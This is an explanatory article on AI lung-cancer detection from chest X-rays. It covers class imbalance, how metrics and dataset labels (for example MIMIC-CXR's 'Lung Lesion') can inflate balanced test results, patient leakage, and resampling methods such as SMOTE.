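# Clinical utility of AI lung-cancer detection on chest X-rays: class imbalance, dataset construction and the limits of balanced test results

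## Background: chest X-rays, lung cancer and how a detector is scored

Software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays is already sold commercially. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) report that England's National Health Service (NHS) has a £21 million fund for deploying diagnostic AI and that two suppliers of chest X-ray software are taking part. Developers train such detectors on many X-rays whose outcome they already know, but few X-rays show cancer. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) followed up 93,326 X-rays that UK family doctors had requested and counted 558 lung cancers, about one for every 167 X-rays. Statisticians call this lopsidedness class imbalance. Researchers often deal with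 it by discarding most of the healthy scans before training, and many then report results on a balanced test set, in which half the scans show cancer, a mixture no clinic sees. How useful a good result on such a test set is to a patient depends partly on the X-ray itself and the reason for taking it, and partly on which score the researchers chose to report.

### What an X-ray shows and what it hides

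An X-ray machine sends a beam through the chest and records what comes out the other side. Air-filled lung lets most of the beam through and looks dark, while bone, heart and blood vessels absorb more of it and look pale. A tumour usually appears as a pale spot, which radiologists call a nodule, or a mass if it is large. Sometimes the only sign is indirect, such as a collapsed piece of lung or swollen lymph nodes where the airways enter the lung.

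A chest X-ray flattens the whole depth of the chest into one image, so a tumour overlaps with everything in front of and behind it. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, attribute the high rate of missed cancers and radiologists' poor agreement with one another to this overlap and the image's limited contrast. Japan's health ministry, in *On Lung Cancer Screening* (2025), lists the collarbone, heart and diaphragm as structures that hide lesions, and adds that faint shadows are hard to see anywhere in the image. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* identifies the top of the lung and the area around its root as further blind spots.

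Some lung tumours are not visible on a chest X-ray. Yoo and colleagues studied 48 people in a US screening trial who were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year of their first X-ray. Two radiologists who knew the diagnosis reviewed those X-rays and saw a nodule in 34, another suspicious sign in three, and no sign of cancer in 11. Older studies that Yoo and colleagues cite found higher rates, with up to 90% of cancers in the outer lung and 65–70% of those near the centre visible in retrospect on X-rays taken before diagnosis. Hindsight inflates these figures, because a tumour is much easier to spot once you know where it is. The extra cancers a detector could most plausibly find are those that were visible but went unreported.

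In everyday practice, X-rays miss about a fifth to a quarter of lung cancers in people with symptoms. Dwyer-Hemmings and Fairhead (2021), in *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, pooled five studies and found that X-rays detected 81% of cancers. Bradley, Hatton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating lung cancer risk from chest X-ray and symptoms*, studied nearly 9,000 people. *Evaluation of imaging techniques for early detection of intrathoracic cancers* reports that X-rays in that study detected 75% of the cancers found within a year and correctly cleared 90% of the people without cancer. The relative frequency of correct all-clears is much less certain than the detection rate. Dwyer-Hemmings and Fairhead estimated it at 68%, with a confidence interval of 49% to 87%.

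A suspicious X-ray therefore leads to a CT scan. CT sends beams through the body from all around and computes cross-sections, which removes the overlap. It also costs more, is harder to get and exposes the patient to more radiation. By the Japanese ministry's figures, a low-dose CT delivers 0.65 to 1.5 millisieverts against 0.021 for an X-ray, about 30 to 70 times as much. Under English guidance, the CT should take place within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. But Woznitza and colleagues put the median wait for a chest CT at 15 days in April 2025, and a detector's false alarms add patients to that queue.

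### Three uses of the same image

Most of the research on AI detectors in Britain concerns people with symptoms. Someone with a lasting cough or chest pain sees a family doctor, and unless they are coughing up blood, the first test is usually a chest X-ray. Family doctors in England request about 2.2 million of these a year. The symptoms are a poor guide to who has cancer. According to *The incidence of lung cancer amongst primary care chest radiograph referrals*, fewer than 1 in 200 primary care patients with a persistent cough have lung cancer. Estimates of the share of these X-rays that belong to patients with cancer range from 0.6%, by Woznitza and colleagues, to 1.4%, in an earlier study that Bramley and colleagues cite. Bramley and colleagues use 1%, reasoning that up to a fifth of the cancers do not show on the X-ray.

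Opportunistic reading uses an X-ray taken for another reason, such as suspected pneumonia or a check before an operation. The radiologist isn't looking for cancer and can easily miss a small nodule, so the detector serves as a second check. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* evaluates this arrangement in two hospitals. Yoo and colleagues note that patients whose cancer is found by chance on a routine X-ray have a better outlook, because their tumours tend to be smaller and at an earlier stage. They also acknowledge that some of these may be slow-growing cancers that would never have been fatal, so finding more of them would not necessarily save lives.

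That concession matters most in screening, where a health service invites people without symptoms to be tested. Finding more cancers, or finding them earlier, does little to prove that screening saves lives. A patient diagnosed earlier lives longer after diagnosis even if they die on the same day they would have died anyway. Convincing evidence comes from randomised trials that count deaths, and two very large American trials of this kind included chest X-rays.

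Investigators in the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian trial (PLCO) randomised 154,901 people aged 55 to 74, both smokers and non-smokers, to either the offer of a yearly chest X-ray for four years or usual care. *Screening by chest radiograph and lung cancer mortality* (Oken, Hocking and colleagues, 2011) reported 1,213 lung-cancer deaths in the screened group and 1,230 in the usual-care group after up to 13 years. The ratio of the death rates was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.22). Neither poor attendance nor screening in the usual-care group easily explains this result, since attendance was at least 79% in each round and only 11% of the usual-care group had screening elsewhere.

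The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) instead tested whether low-dose CT does better than X-ray. It enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years or more, and gave each person three yearly screens with one of the two methods. Lung cancer killed 247 per 100,000 people a year in the CT group and 309 in the X-ray group, a reduction of 20%. The X-ray group's results also show how hard it is to detect lung cancer on an X-ray. Doctors diagnosed 279 cancers after a positive X-ray and 137 after a negative one, so radiologists caught about two-thirds of the cancers that were found around the screening rounds. Of their positive readings, 94.5% were false alarms.

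American guidelines now recommend yearly low-dose CT for people with a long smoking history (see the table in *Peutz-Jeghers Syndrome and lung cancer*). Japan, by contrast, has run public X-ray screening since 1987. In *Proposals for Evidence-Based Lung Cancer Screening in Japan* (2025), the country's National Cancer Center gave the yearly X-ray its top grade for everyone aged 40 to 79, whether they smoke or not. The health ministry's *On Cancer Screening* (2026) keeps CT for heavy smokers at the pilot stage.

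The Japanese case for X-ray screening rests on case-control studies, which compare the screening histories of people who died of lung cancer with those of similar people who did not. *Observational Study on Actual Cancer Screening Participation and Outcomes* counts four, all from the 1990s, and warns that smoking and treatment have changed since. An older concern is that people who attend screening tend to look after themselves in other ways, and no case-control study can fully adjust for that. The National Cancer Center also argues that the PLCO results suggested a benefit after six years, before the effect of a few early screens had faded. The six-year ratio in the abstract by Oken and colleagues, which covers only participants who would have qualified for NLST, was 0.94, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.10. That is consistent with either a modest benefit or none. On this evidence, PLCO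 deserves more weight than the case-control studies. A company that wants to sell a detector for X-ray screening would have to show that better reading reduces lung-cancer deaths, which PLCO did not show for ordinary reading.

### From a labelled image to a flag

The detector that Yoo and colleagues tested, made by the South Korean company Lunit, is a fair example of how these systems work. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developers trained it on 12,408 X-rays with nodules or masses, which radiologists had checked, and 72,704 normal ones. During training, the network takes in an image and outputs a probability *p* that the abnormality is present. A formula called the loss then measures the error as −log *p* if the label is positive and −log(1 − *p*) if it is negative, so a confident wrong answer produces a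 much larger loss than a hesitant one. An algorithm adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The finished network produces a map of probabilities across the image, and the highest value on the map becomes the score for the whole scan, from 0 to 100. The system flags any scan that scores above a chosen threshold, which was 15 here. A lower threshold would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms.

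### Scoring 10,000 scans

Suppose a hospital runs a detector on 10,000 X-rays, one per patient, and follow-up shows that 100 of the patients had lung cancer. The prevalence, or share of scans with cancer, is then 1%. Suppose the detector flags 80 of the 100 scans with cancer and 990 of the other 9,900. A confusion matrix is a table that sorts the scans by whether the detector flagged them and whether the patient had cancer.

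| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives, TP) | 990 (false positives, FP) | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 8,910 (true negatives, TN) | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Nearly all the usual scores are ratios calculated from these cells. For comparison, the last column below gives the scores of a system that never flags anything.

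| Measure | What it is | Formula | Detector | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of cancers flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cancer scans left unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV, precision) | Share of flagged scans that are cancer | TP / (TP + FP) | 7.5% | undefined |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged scans free of cancer | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.8% | 99% |
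| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.14 | 0 |
| Accuracy | Share of all scans classified correctly | (TP + TN) / all scans | 89.9% | 99% |

The bottom row shows the accuracy paradox. A system that never finds cancer is right about 9,900 scans in 10,000, so it has higher accuracy than a detector that finds four cancers in five. If the detector still missed 20 cancers, it would have to cut its false alarms from 990 to fewer than 80 to score higher, which requires a specificity above 99.2%. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a needless CT the same weight, so when healthy scans outnumber cancers 99 to 1, the score depends mostly on the number of needless CTs.

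NPV has a milder version of the same fault. The NPV here is 99.8%, but 99% of these patients were free of cancer before the test. A clear result lowers a patient's risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 450. The PPV is low, since only about 1 in 13 flagged patients has cancer. That is no worse than human reading in a population where cancer is rare. The radiologists in NLST's X-ray group had a PPV of 5.5%.

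F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It leaves out true negatives, so correctly passing thousands of healthy scans does not raise the score. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values. With 80% and 7.5%, F1 is 0.14, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.44.

Sensitivity is calculated from only the cancer column of the confusion matrix and specificity from only the other column, so neither depends directly on the ratio of cancers to healthy scans. PPV, NPV, F1 and accuracy use both columns and change with prevalence, which is why they can look so different on a balanced test set. Prevalence also matters when choosing a threshold. Yoo and colleagues' threshold of 15 came from the Youden criterion, which picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest and so gives a percentage point of either the same value. Among these 10,000 scans, one point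 of sensitivity is one cancer, while one point of specificity is 99 false alarms. A hospital might accept 99 more false alarms to find one more cancer, but it should make that choice deliberately.

The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scan scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cancer scan, with ties counting half. The 10,000 scans make 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs. The detector flagged only the cancer scan in 80 × 8,910 = 712,800 pairs, so the cancer scan scored higher in those. It flagged only the non-cancer scan in 20 × 990 = 19,800 pairs, where the cancer scan scored lower. It flagged both scans or neither in the remaining 257,400 pairs, so the flags don't show which scored higher. The AUC could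 therefore be anything from 0.72 to 0.98, depending on how the detector's scores rank the scans in those pairs. The system that never flags has an AUC of 0.5 if it gives every scan the same score, the same as random guessing. A high AUC means that the scores rank the scans well, but it doesn't show how many cancers a hospital would miss, or how many CTs it would order, at the threshold it uses.

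## Choosing the cancer scans and the healthy scans

A confusion matrix requires scans that have already been sorted into cancer and non-cancer. That sorting is hard, and researchers who need thousands of scans usually leave it to software. *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024) describes a typical case in enough detail to check. The team, from the University of Edinburgh and NHS Lothian, wanted a detector that explains each result in terms radiologists use, such as "mass" or "nodule". To train it, they needed X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports. They got these from a public archive, but its labels do not record cancer.

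### From 227,827 studies to 2,374 scans

The archive is MIMIC-CXR, which covers emergency-department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. Rafferty and colleagues give its size as 227,827 chest X-rays, but that is the number of studies. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, count 377,110 images. A study is one examination with one report, and it often includes a front view and a side view. The error does not affect the Edinburgh results, but the distinction matters because each label applies to a whole study. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2024) defines a positive label as meaning that the finding is present on at least one of the study's images. A front image therefore gets a positive label even if the nodule shows only from the side.

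The team kept only PA (posterior-anterior) images, for which the beam enters through the patient's back. Patients usually stand for these, while those too ill to stand get the reverse view, AP, often in bed. A network trained on both could learn that bedside images tend to come from sicker people, so the team chose a single view to limit this confounding. The choice probably also makes the data more like family-doctor referrals, since most of those patients can stand. However, it seems to have excluded many positive scans. Johnson and colleagues count 6,129 studies with a positive "Lung Lesion" label in the training part of the archive alone, while Rafferty and colleagues report only 1,187 PA scans with that label.

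Of the archive's 14 labels, the team used "Lung Lesion" for its cancer class and "No Finding" for its healthy class. Healthy scans were far more common. In the archive's entire training set, "No Finding" studies outnumber "Lung Lesion" studies by 75,163 to 6,129, or about 12 to 1. The team considered it infeasible to add altered copies of the lesion scans with matching reports, so it kept all 1,187 lesion scans and randomly selected 1,187 healthy ones, for a total of 2,374.

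The paper reports using 1,923 scans for training and 238 for testing, which leaves 213 of the 2,374 scans unexplained. These are probably a validation set, which developers hold back to tune a model before the final test. The numbers are consistent with setting aside about a tenth of all the scans for testing, then about a tenth of the remaining 2,136 for validation.

### What "Lung Lesion" records

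Johnson and colleagues assigned these labels by running two programs, NegBio and CheXpert, over the written reports, without anyone looking at the images. CheXpert searches a report for phrases that belong to each finding, then uses the surrounding words to class each mention as positive, negative ("no pneumothorax") or uncertain. If a report mentions a finding several times, a positive mention overrides the rest. *Appendix A*, a keyword list that another group adapted from CheXpert for children's X-rays, gives an idea of the phrases behind "Lung Lesion": mass, lump, nodule, lesion, carcinoma, neoplasm and tumour.

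A scan therefore entered the Edinburgh cancer class because a radiologist had described some kind of lump. In *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images*, Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) write that most nodules visible on chest X-rays are benign, and put the cancerous share at about 40%. They add that X-rays show calcified nodules, which are usually benign, more readily than the softer or hazier ones that are more likely to be cancer. If 40% held for the Edinburgh scans, about 475 of the 1,187 would show cancer. The real number can't be determined from the labels, but it could be a good deal higher because the cancer class also includes masses, which are more often malignant than small nodules.

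The software also misreads reports. A radiologist labelled 687 of them by hand to check it. Going by the error rates that Johnson and colleagues published, the software found 56 of the 66 reports that mentioned a lesion and wrongly flagged nine others, so about one in seven of the reports it flagged did not mention a lesion. That share is probably higher in the full archive, because PPV falls with prevalence and lesion mentions are rarer there. Nearly 10% of the hand-checked reports mentioned a lesion, compared with less than 4% of the archive by the software's count. The software also missed the uncertainty in all eight reports where the radiologist had hedged about a lesion, so some of the archive's firm labels probably come from reports of only a "possible nodule".

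If a radiologist missed a cancer and nothing else on the scan was abnormal, the scan is labelled "No Finding" and can end up among the healthy ones. There will be few such scans. Even if one "healthy" scan in 500 had a missed cancer, the Edinburgh set would contain only two or three. The larger consequence is that the cancer class contains almost no cancers that radiologists overlooked. A detector could score perfectly on these scans and still find no cancers that a radiologist would miss, though the hope of finding them is a main reason for a hospital to buy one.

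There is still a reasonable case for lesion labels. *Learning to detect chest radiographs containing lung nodules using visual attention networks* (2017) describes a detector whose developers trained it on every reported lesion, whether or not a CT scan or biopsy had confirmed cancer, hoping to make it more sensitive to tumours. A radiologist who sees a suspicious nodule should usually order a CT, even though the nodule may prove benign, so software that reproduces this judgement is useful. But it detects nodules, many of which may not be cancers. If 40% of nodules are cancers, a system that flags only genuine nodules has a PPV of 40% for cancer, however high its published precision.

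### What "No Finding" leaves out

CheXpert assigns "No Finding" only when the report describes none of the 12 abnormalities on its main list and none from a further list of phrases. A report that reads "Hyperinflation. No evidence of acute disease" doesn't qualify, because hyperinflation (over-expanded lungs) is on the second list. A scan that shows a pacemaker, tube or other support device can still receive the label.

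On the hand-labelled reports, this rule correctly gave the "No Finding" label to 26 of the 30 entirely normal reports but also gave it to 42 abnormal ones, a precision of 38%. The precision was low partly because the sample contained very few normal reports. If the same error rates held in the full archive, where about a third of studies carry the label, roughly one "No Finding" label in eight would be wrong. Most of the Edinburgh team's healthy scans are therefore probably normal, which creates a different problem, because a clinic's cancer-free patients are much less healthy than the people in these scans.

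Someone without lung cancer may still have pneumonia, fluid around the lung, a scar from an old infection or a broken rib. The Edinburgh selection removes nearly all such people. In the training part of MIMIC-CXR, only about a third of the studies without a positive lesion label are "No Finding". The archive used in *Learning to detect chest radiographs containing lung nodules using visual attention networks* had 101,766 normal examinations, 23,132 with a lesion and 305,169 with some other abnormality. Keeping only the normal examinations as negatives would discard three-quarters of those without a lesion. Family doctors' patients probably have fewer abnormalities than hospital patients, but they had the X-ray because of symptoms, and many of those symptoms have a cause that is visible on the X-ray.

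Conditions of this kind cause many false alarms. In *Deep learning-based algorithm for lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, Shimazaki, Ueda and colleagues (2022) used CT to identify the cause of each of their detector's 20 false marks. Five were calcified nodules, five were arteries, four were net-like shadowing in the lung and two were thickened patches of the lung's lining. The rest included a rib fracture and a lymph node. Arteries appear on every normal scan, but a radiologist who noticed most of the other findings would have reported them, and the scan would have lost its "No Finding" label. A report that mentions a nodule, even a calcified one, puts the scan in the Edinburgh cancer class, where flagging it counts as a success. All of Shimazaki and colleagues' test patients had cancer, so their list is only a rough guide to false alarms in people without it.

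The result is a spectrum effect, a change in sensitivity or specificity because the mix of easy and hard cases differs. Neither measure depends directly on how many healthy scans there are for each cancer, but both depend on which healthy scans and which cancers. Suppose a detector correctly leaves 95% of normal scans unflagged, but only 80% of scans with some other disease. A test with only normal scans as negatives gives a specificity of 95%. If three in four negatives have another disease, the specificity is

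0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 80% = 83.75%

and false alarms more than triple, from 5 to about 16 per 100 patients without cancer. The two rates are invented, but it would be surprising if a detector found diseased lungs as easy to clear as normal ones. Adding thousands more normal scans to the test set would bring the class ratio closer to the clinic's and leave this error exactly where it was.

Sensitivity also depends on which cancers are included. Shimazaki and colleagues' detector found 60 of the 64 tumours larger than 30 mm but only 22 of the 53 that were 20 mm or smaller. Its overall sensitivity of 73% reflects the mix of tumour sizes at one hospital, and would have been higher on a test set with a higher proportion of large tumours.

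The Edinburgh team's 2025 follow-up, *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, addresses part of the problem. It uses six classes instead of two, and 35,893 image–report pairs, about 15 times as many as before. In the two-class dataset, a network could score well by labelling every abnormal scan as cancer. That strategy fails when other lung diseases have their own classes, so a good score in the follow-up is better evidence that the model has learned something about cancer in particular. However, the cancer class still depends on what radiologists wrote, and a clinic will also see patients who fit none of the six classes or more than one.

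### Better evidence and fewer cases

The reference standard is the evidence used to decide whether a scan counts as cancer. Report text takes the least work to use. Once software can extract labels from it, labelling another 100,000 scans takes almost no extra effort, which is why the largest archives rely on it. Asking radiologists to look at the images again takes expert time. It avoids the software's misreadings but not the limits of the X-ray itself, since a nodule hidden behind a rib looks like normal lung to the second reader too.

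CT avoids the overlap. In *Better performance of deep learning pulmonary nodule detection using chest radiography*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2024) tested how much labels confirmed on CT improve a detector. They trained the same type of network on two datasets, each with equal numbers of nodule and normal scans. One had 7,218 American scans from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive, with labels from report text. The other had 4,446 scans from AI-HUB, a Korean public collection in which radiologists had confirmed the nodules on CT. On scans from another Korean hospital, also labelled with the help of CT, the AUC was 0.88 for the network trained with CT labels and 0.71 for the one trained with report labels. On a Vietnamese set that radiologists had labelled from the X-rays alone, the AUCs were 0.78 and 0.73.

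Better labels are probably not the whole explanation. The network with CT labels was trained on Korean patients, which may have helped it on the Korean test, and its lead was much smaller on the Vietnamese scans. But it scored higher on both tests despite training on fewer scans. When Kim and colleagues tested both networks on held-back NIH scans, the network with report labels did better, scoring 0.78 against 0.63. A team that tested only on NIH scans would therefore have chosen the network that did worse on the other two tests. The NIH gap may partly reflect differences between the hospitals, and it may also arise because a network trained on report labels learns to reproduce their mistakes, which raises its score on a test with the same kind of labels.

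Pathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, gives the most reliable positive labels. Shimazaki and colleagues included only patients whose surgical specimens confirmed cancer, and used one X-ray from each. They found 780 such patients in twelve and a half years of records at one Japanese hospital, and used 629 for training and 151 for testing. A positive label in this dataset doesn't always mean primary lung cancer, because about one tumour in seven was a lymphoma or had spread to the lung from a cancer elsewhere. Requiring a surgical specimen also leaves out the many people with advanced lung cancer who never have an operation. The team excluded X-rays on which radiologists couldn't find the tumour even with the CT scan beside them. This makes sense for training, because a network can't learn to outline something nobody can see, but it raises the sensitivity measured in the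 test by removing patients whose cancer wasn't visible on the X-ray.

Following patients up through medical records or a cancer registry is the only one of these methods that also checks the negatives. A biopsy confirms cancer in a flagged patient, but it can't show whether patients who weren't biopsied have cancer. Follow-up finds cancers that radiologists overlooked, so those scans can be labelled correctly. It is slow, requires access to patients' later records, and yields few positives because cancer is so rare among unselected patients. Some of the tumours it finds will not have been visible on the X-ray. These labels are poorly suited to training, but they are good for testing because patients need to know how often an X-ray misses cancer for any reason. Developers can reasonably train on labels that are easier to obtain if they test on labels from follow-up.

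In the public datasets, the numbers fall quickly as the evidence improves. The table's sizes for CheXpert Plus and IU X-ray, two archives with written reports, come from *CCS* (2026), a paper on software that drafts radiology reports.

| Dataset | Contents | Evidence behind the labels | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 images; 6,129 training studies labelled "Lung Lesion" | Report text | Johnson and colleagues |
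| CheXpert Plus | 223,462 image–report pairs from 64,725 patients | Report text, with radiologists' labels for small validation and test sets | *CCS* |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 images; 5,156 labelled only as nodule or mass | Report text | Kim and colleagues |
| IU X-ray | 7,470 images with 3,955 reports | Report text | *CCS* |
| VinBig | 15,000 images | Three radiologists marking each image | Kim and colleagues |
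| AI-HUB | 3,500 nodule scans and 10,000 normal scans | CT | Kim and colleagues |
| JSRT | 154 patients with a nodule | CT, with a benign or malignant label | Horry and colleagues |
| LIDC-IDRI | 96 patients with a PA X-ray and a diagnosis | CT, with a benign or malignant label | Horry and colleagues |

In 2020, Horry and colleagues searched for public chest X-rays with information on malignancy and found only the last two sets, which have 250 patients in total. The Edinburgh team also needed written reports, and the archives that offer large numbers of reports take their labels from them.

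### The same patient in training and testing

People with a lung nodule tend to have repeat X-rays that show the same nodule, the same ribs and perhaps the same pacemaker. If one of these images is in the training set and another is in the test set, the network can classify the test image correctly by matching it to the training image, without having learned anything that would help with a new patient. This is called leakage, and it inflates test results.

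Many patients in MIMIC-CXR have more than one scan, so the same patient's scans could end up in both the training and test sets. *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (2024), a review of software that writes reports, gives an average of 3.5 reports per patient. Rafferty and colleagues describe their split only by its size, so it is unclear whether they kept each patient's scans together. If they split scan by scan at random, with 81% going into training, a test scan from a patient with one other scan in the dataset had an 81% chance of that other scan being in the training set. For a patient with two other scans, the chance that at least one was in the training set was 96%.

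The team took every PA lesion scan it could find, including repeat scans of the same patient, but drew its healthy scans from a much larger pool, where it was less likely to pick the same person twice. Leakage would therefore tend to inflate sensitivity more than specificity.

Preventing leakage takes very little work. MIMIC-CXR comes with a patient number for every image and a recommended split that keeps each patient's images in one part. The drawback of that split is that its test patients were chosen to cover every type of abnormality, and 89% of the test studies have a finding, compared with 77% in training. A team that doesn't use the recommended split can still prevent leakage by dividing its own selection by patient number.

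Other teams have taken more care, or at least reported more. Horry and colleagues drew their 6,085 test images from the official NIH test split so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. *CLEAR* (2026), which describes a newer model based on clinical concepts, includes a table of the patients in each part of its data. Kim and colleagues removed repeat images of the same person from the AI-HUB data but mention no such step for the NIH archive, which has more than three images per patient. Any remaining repeats could be another reason their NIH network did comparatively well on NIH scans. Shimazaki and colleagues used one X-ray per patient and tested on X-rays from a later period than those used for training, which is closer to how a hospital would use the software.

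### When the label and the explanation come from the same report

The Edinburgh detector's design, called a concept bottleneck, creates a further difficulty. One network scores the X-ray for a list of concepts such as "mass" or "nodule". A second, simpler model uses those scores to classify the X-ray as cancer or healthy. The user is shown the top-scoring concept as the reason for the classification.

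A consultant radiologist chose the concepts by reading 100 reports and highlighting phrases that would matter in a diagnosis. Of the 28 phrases, 24 point to cancer and four to a healthy scan. A radiologist later grouped the phrases into six clusters. Software searched every report for the phrases, ignoring negated ones, and recorded which were present. The first network learned to predict these records from the image, and the second model learned to predict the archive's label from them.

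But the archive's label also came from searching the same report for much the same words. The team's list includes mass, nodule, carcinoma, neoplasm and tumour, all of which match terms in the adapted CheXpert list for "Lung Lesion". Phrases such as "lungs clear" and "unremarkable" are typical of reports labelled "No Finding". The second model can therefore do well by reproducing CheXpert's keyword rule, which requires no medical knowledge beyond the keywords.

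This circularity hides mistakes. Suppose a radiologist writes that the nodule described last year was only a nipple shadow. Both searches could match the word "nodule" and miss that the radiologist was dismissing it. The scan would then carry the concept "nodule" and the label "Lung Lesion". A detector that answered "cancer, because of a nodule" would be scored as correct on both the diagnosis and the explanation, even though the patient's lungs were clear.

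The first network still has to find its concepts in the image, so good results are not guaranteed. A doctor may take agreement between the model's explanation and its prediction as a sign that both are right, but with this design the two would often agree even when both were wrong, so their agreement is not a reliable check. It would help to take either the concepts or the cancer labels from an independent source. A radiologist could mark the concepts on the images without seeing the reports, or the cancer labels could come from CT, pathology or patient follow-up. The 2025 follow-up study partly addresses this by comparing the model's explanations with expert radiologists' annotations.

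## Balancing the training data

However carefully a team labels its scans, it ends up with far more healthy ones than cancers, and a network can reach a very low loss on that mixture while learning almost nothing about cancer. Suppose the 10,000 X-rays from the worked example, 100 of them with cancer, are now training data. A network that ignores the image and outputs a probability of 1% every time has an average loss of

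−0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99 = 0.056

If 1% of the training scans show cancer, a network can reach an average cross-entropy loss of 0.056 by giving every scan a 1% probability of cancer. Training finds this constant output quickly, because it takes only a small adjustment to the end of the network. Learning to recognise tumours can then reduce the loss by at most 0.056. If half the scans showed cancer, the best constant output would be 50%, with an average loss of 0.693, so learning to recognise tumours could reduce the loss by much more.

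The algorithm also adjusts the weights after each small batch of scans, often 32. At 1% prevalence, nearly three in four batches contain no cancer (0.99³² ≈ 0.72), and those batches only push scores down.

Some apparent failures to learn come from a badly placed threshold. A network trained at 1% prevalence seldom gives any scan a cancer probability above 50%, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flags almost nobody, even if its scores rank the scans well. Lowering the threshold fixes this without retraining. If the problem is instead that 100 tumours are too few to show how tumours vary, changing the class ratio won't help much, because there are still only 100 patients with cancer. A fair test of a balancing method therefore compares a network trained with it to the same network trained on the original data and given a lower threshold.

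### Discarding healthy scans

Random undersampling keeps every cancer scan and a random selection of the healthy scans, as the Edinburgh team did with its 1,187 of each. At a 1:1 ratio, our hospital would keep 100 healthy scans and discard 9,800. Training becomes much faster, but the discarded scans contain most of the harmless variation that a detector needs to recognise, such as old scars, odd ribs and prominent arteries. The result also depends on which 100 healthy scans are kept.

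One-Sided Selection, which Miroslav Kubat and Stan Matwin introduced in 1997, chooses what to discard. It works in three steps:

1. Keep all the cancers and one random healthy scan.
2. Give every other healthy scan the label of its nearest neighbour in the kept set, and add the ones that get the wrong label. Discard the rest as redundant, since the kept scans already classify them correctly.
3. Look for pairs of one cancer and one healthy scan that are each other's nearest neighbour, known as Tomek links. Discard the healthy scan in each pair, on the grounds that it is either mislabelled or too close to the boundary to be a useful example.

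The method is one-sided because it never removes a cancer. It doesn't let the user set the final ratio of healthy scans to cancers, and it needs a measure of distance between scans. If that measure compares pixels, two X-rays are close when the patients have a similar build and the exposures match, and a one-centimetre nodule hardly changes the distance. Step 3 also has a clinical drawback, because it removes healthy scans that closely resemble a cancer, and these are the kind that cause false alarms. The Edinburgh team's follow-up, *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, used One-Sided Selection because most of the scans for its six classes were healthy.

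### Repeating cancers or making new ones

Random oversampling keeps all the healthy scans and repeats the cancer scans until the classes match. Each of the 100 cancer scans would appear 99 times, so the network may memorise those patients' ribs and pacemakers instead of learning what tumours have in common. Training also takes longer.

Oversampling can help when the data are scarce and the added examples are not exact copies. *Lung Cancer Diagnosis Using Deep Attention Based Multiple Instance Learning and Radiomics* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) used CT data on 110 patients, of whom only 28 did not have cancer. The study added artificial cancer-free patients, made by mixing nodules from the real ones, to the training data only. The mean AUC was 0.84 (standard error 0.07) with the artificial patients and 0.70 (standard error 0.11) without them, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.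 Mixing nodules also isn't an option for a detector that takes in a whole X-ray.

The best-known way of making new examples is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. It takes a rare-class example **x**ᵢ, picks one of its nearest rare-class neighbours **x**ⱼ (usually from the closest five), and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

**x**ₙₑw = **x**ᵢ + λ(**x**ⱼ − **x**ᵢ), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

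Interpolating between examples is reasonable for a table of measurements, since averaging a patient aged 60 and one aged 70 gives a plausible patient aged 65. But averaging two X-rays produces a double exposure, with two overlapping ribcages and two tumours, each at half its normal contrast. This unrealistic image is then added to the training set with the label "cancer". *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that theory and experiments are both unfavourable to SMOTE when each example consists of very many numbers, and even a small X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 50,176. Some later methods avoid the double exposure by interpolating between a network's internal summaries of the images instead.

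Another approach is to train a network to generate images of the rare class. About 1% of the scans in the NIH archive are labelled as pneumonia. Ali, Qureshi and colleagues (2023), in *Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images*, used this approach for pneumonia and also undersampled the normal scans. They describe an earlier study in which generated images improved the detection of pneumonia but worsened the detection of fibrosis (scarring of the lung). A generator learns from the same few real cases, so it can't be relied on to produce kinds of tumour that are missing from them.

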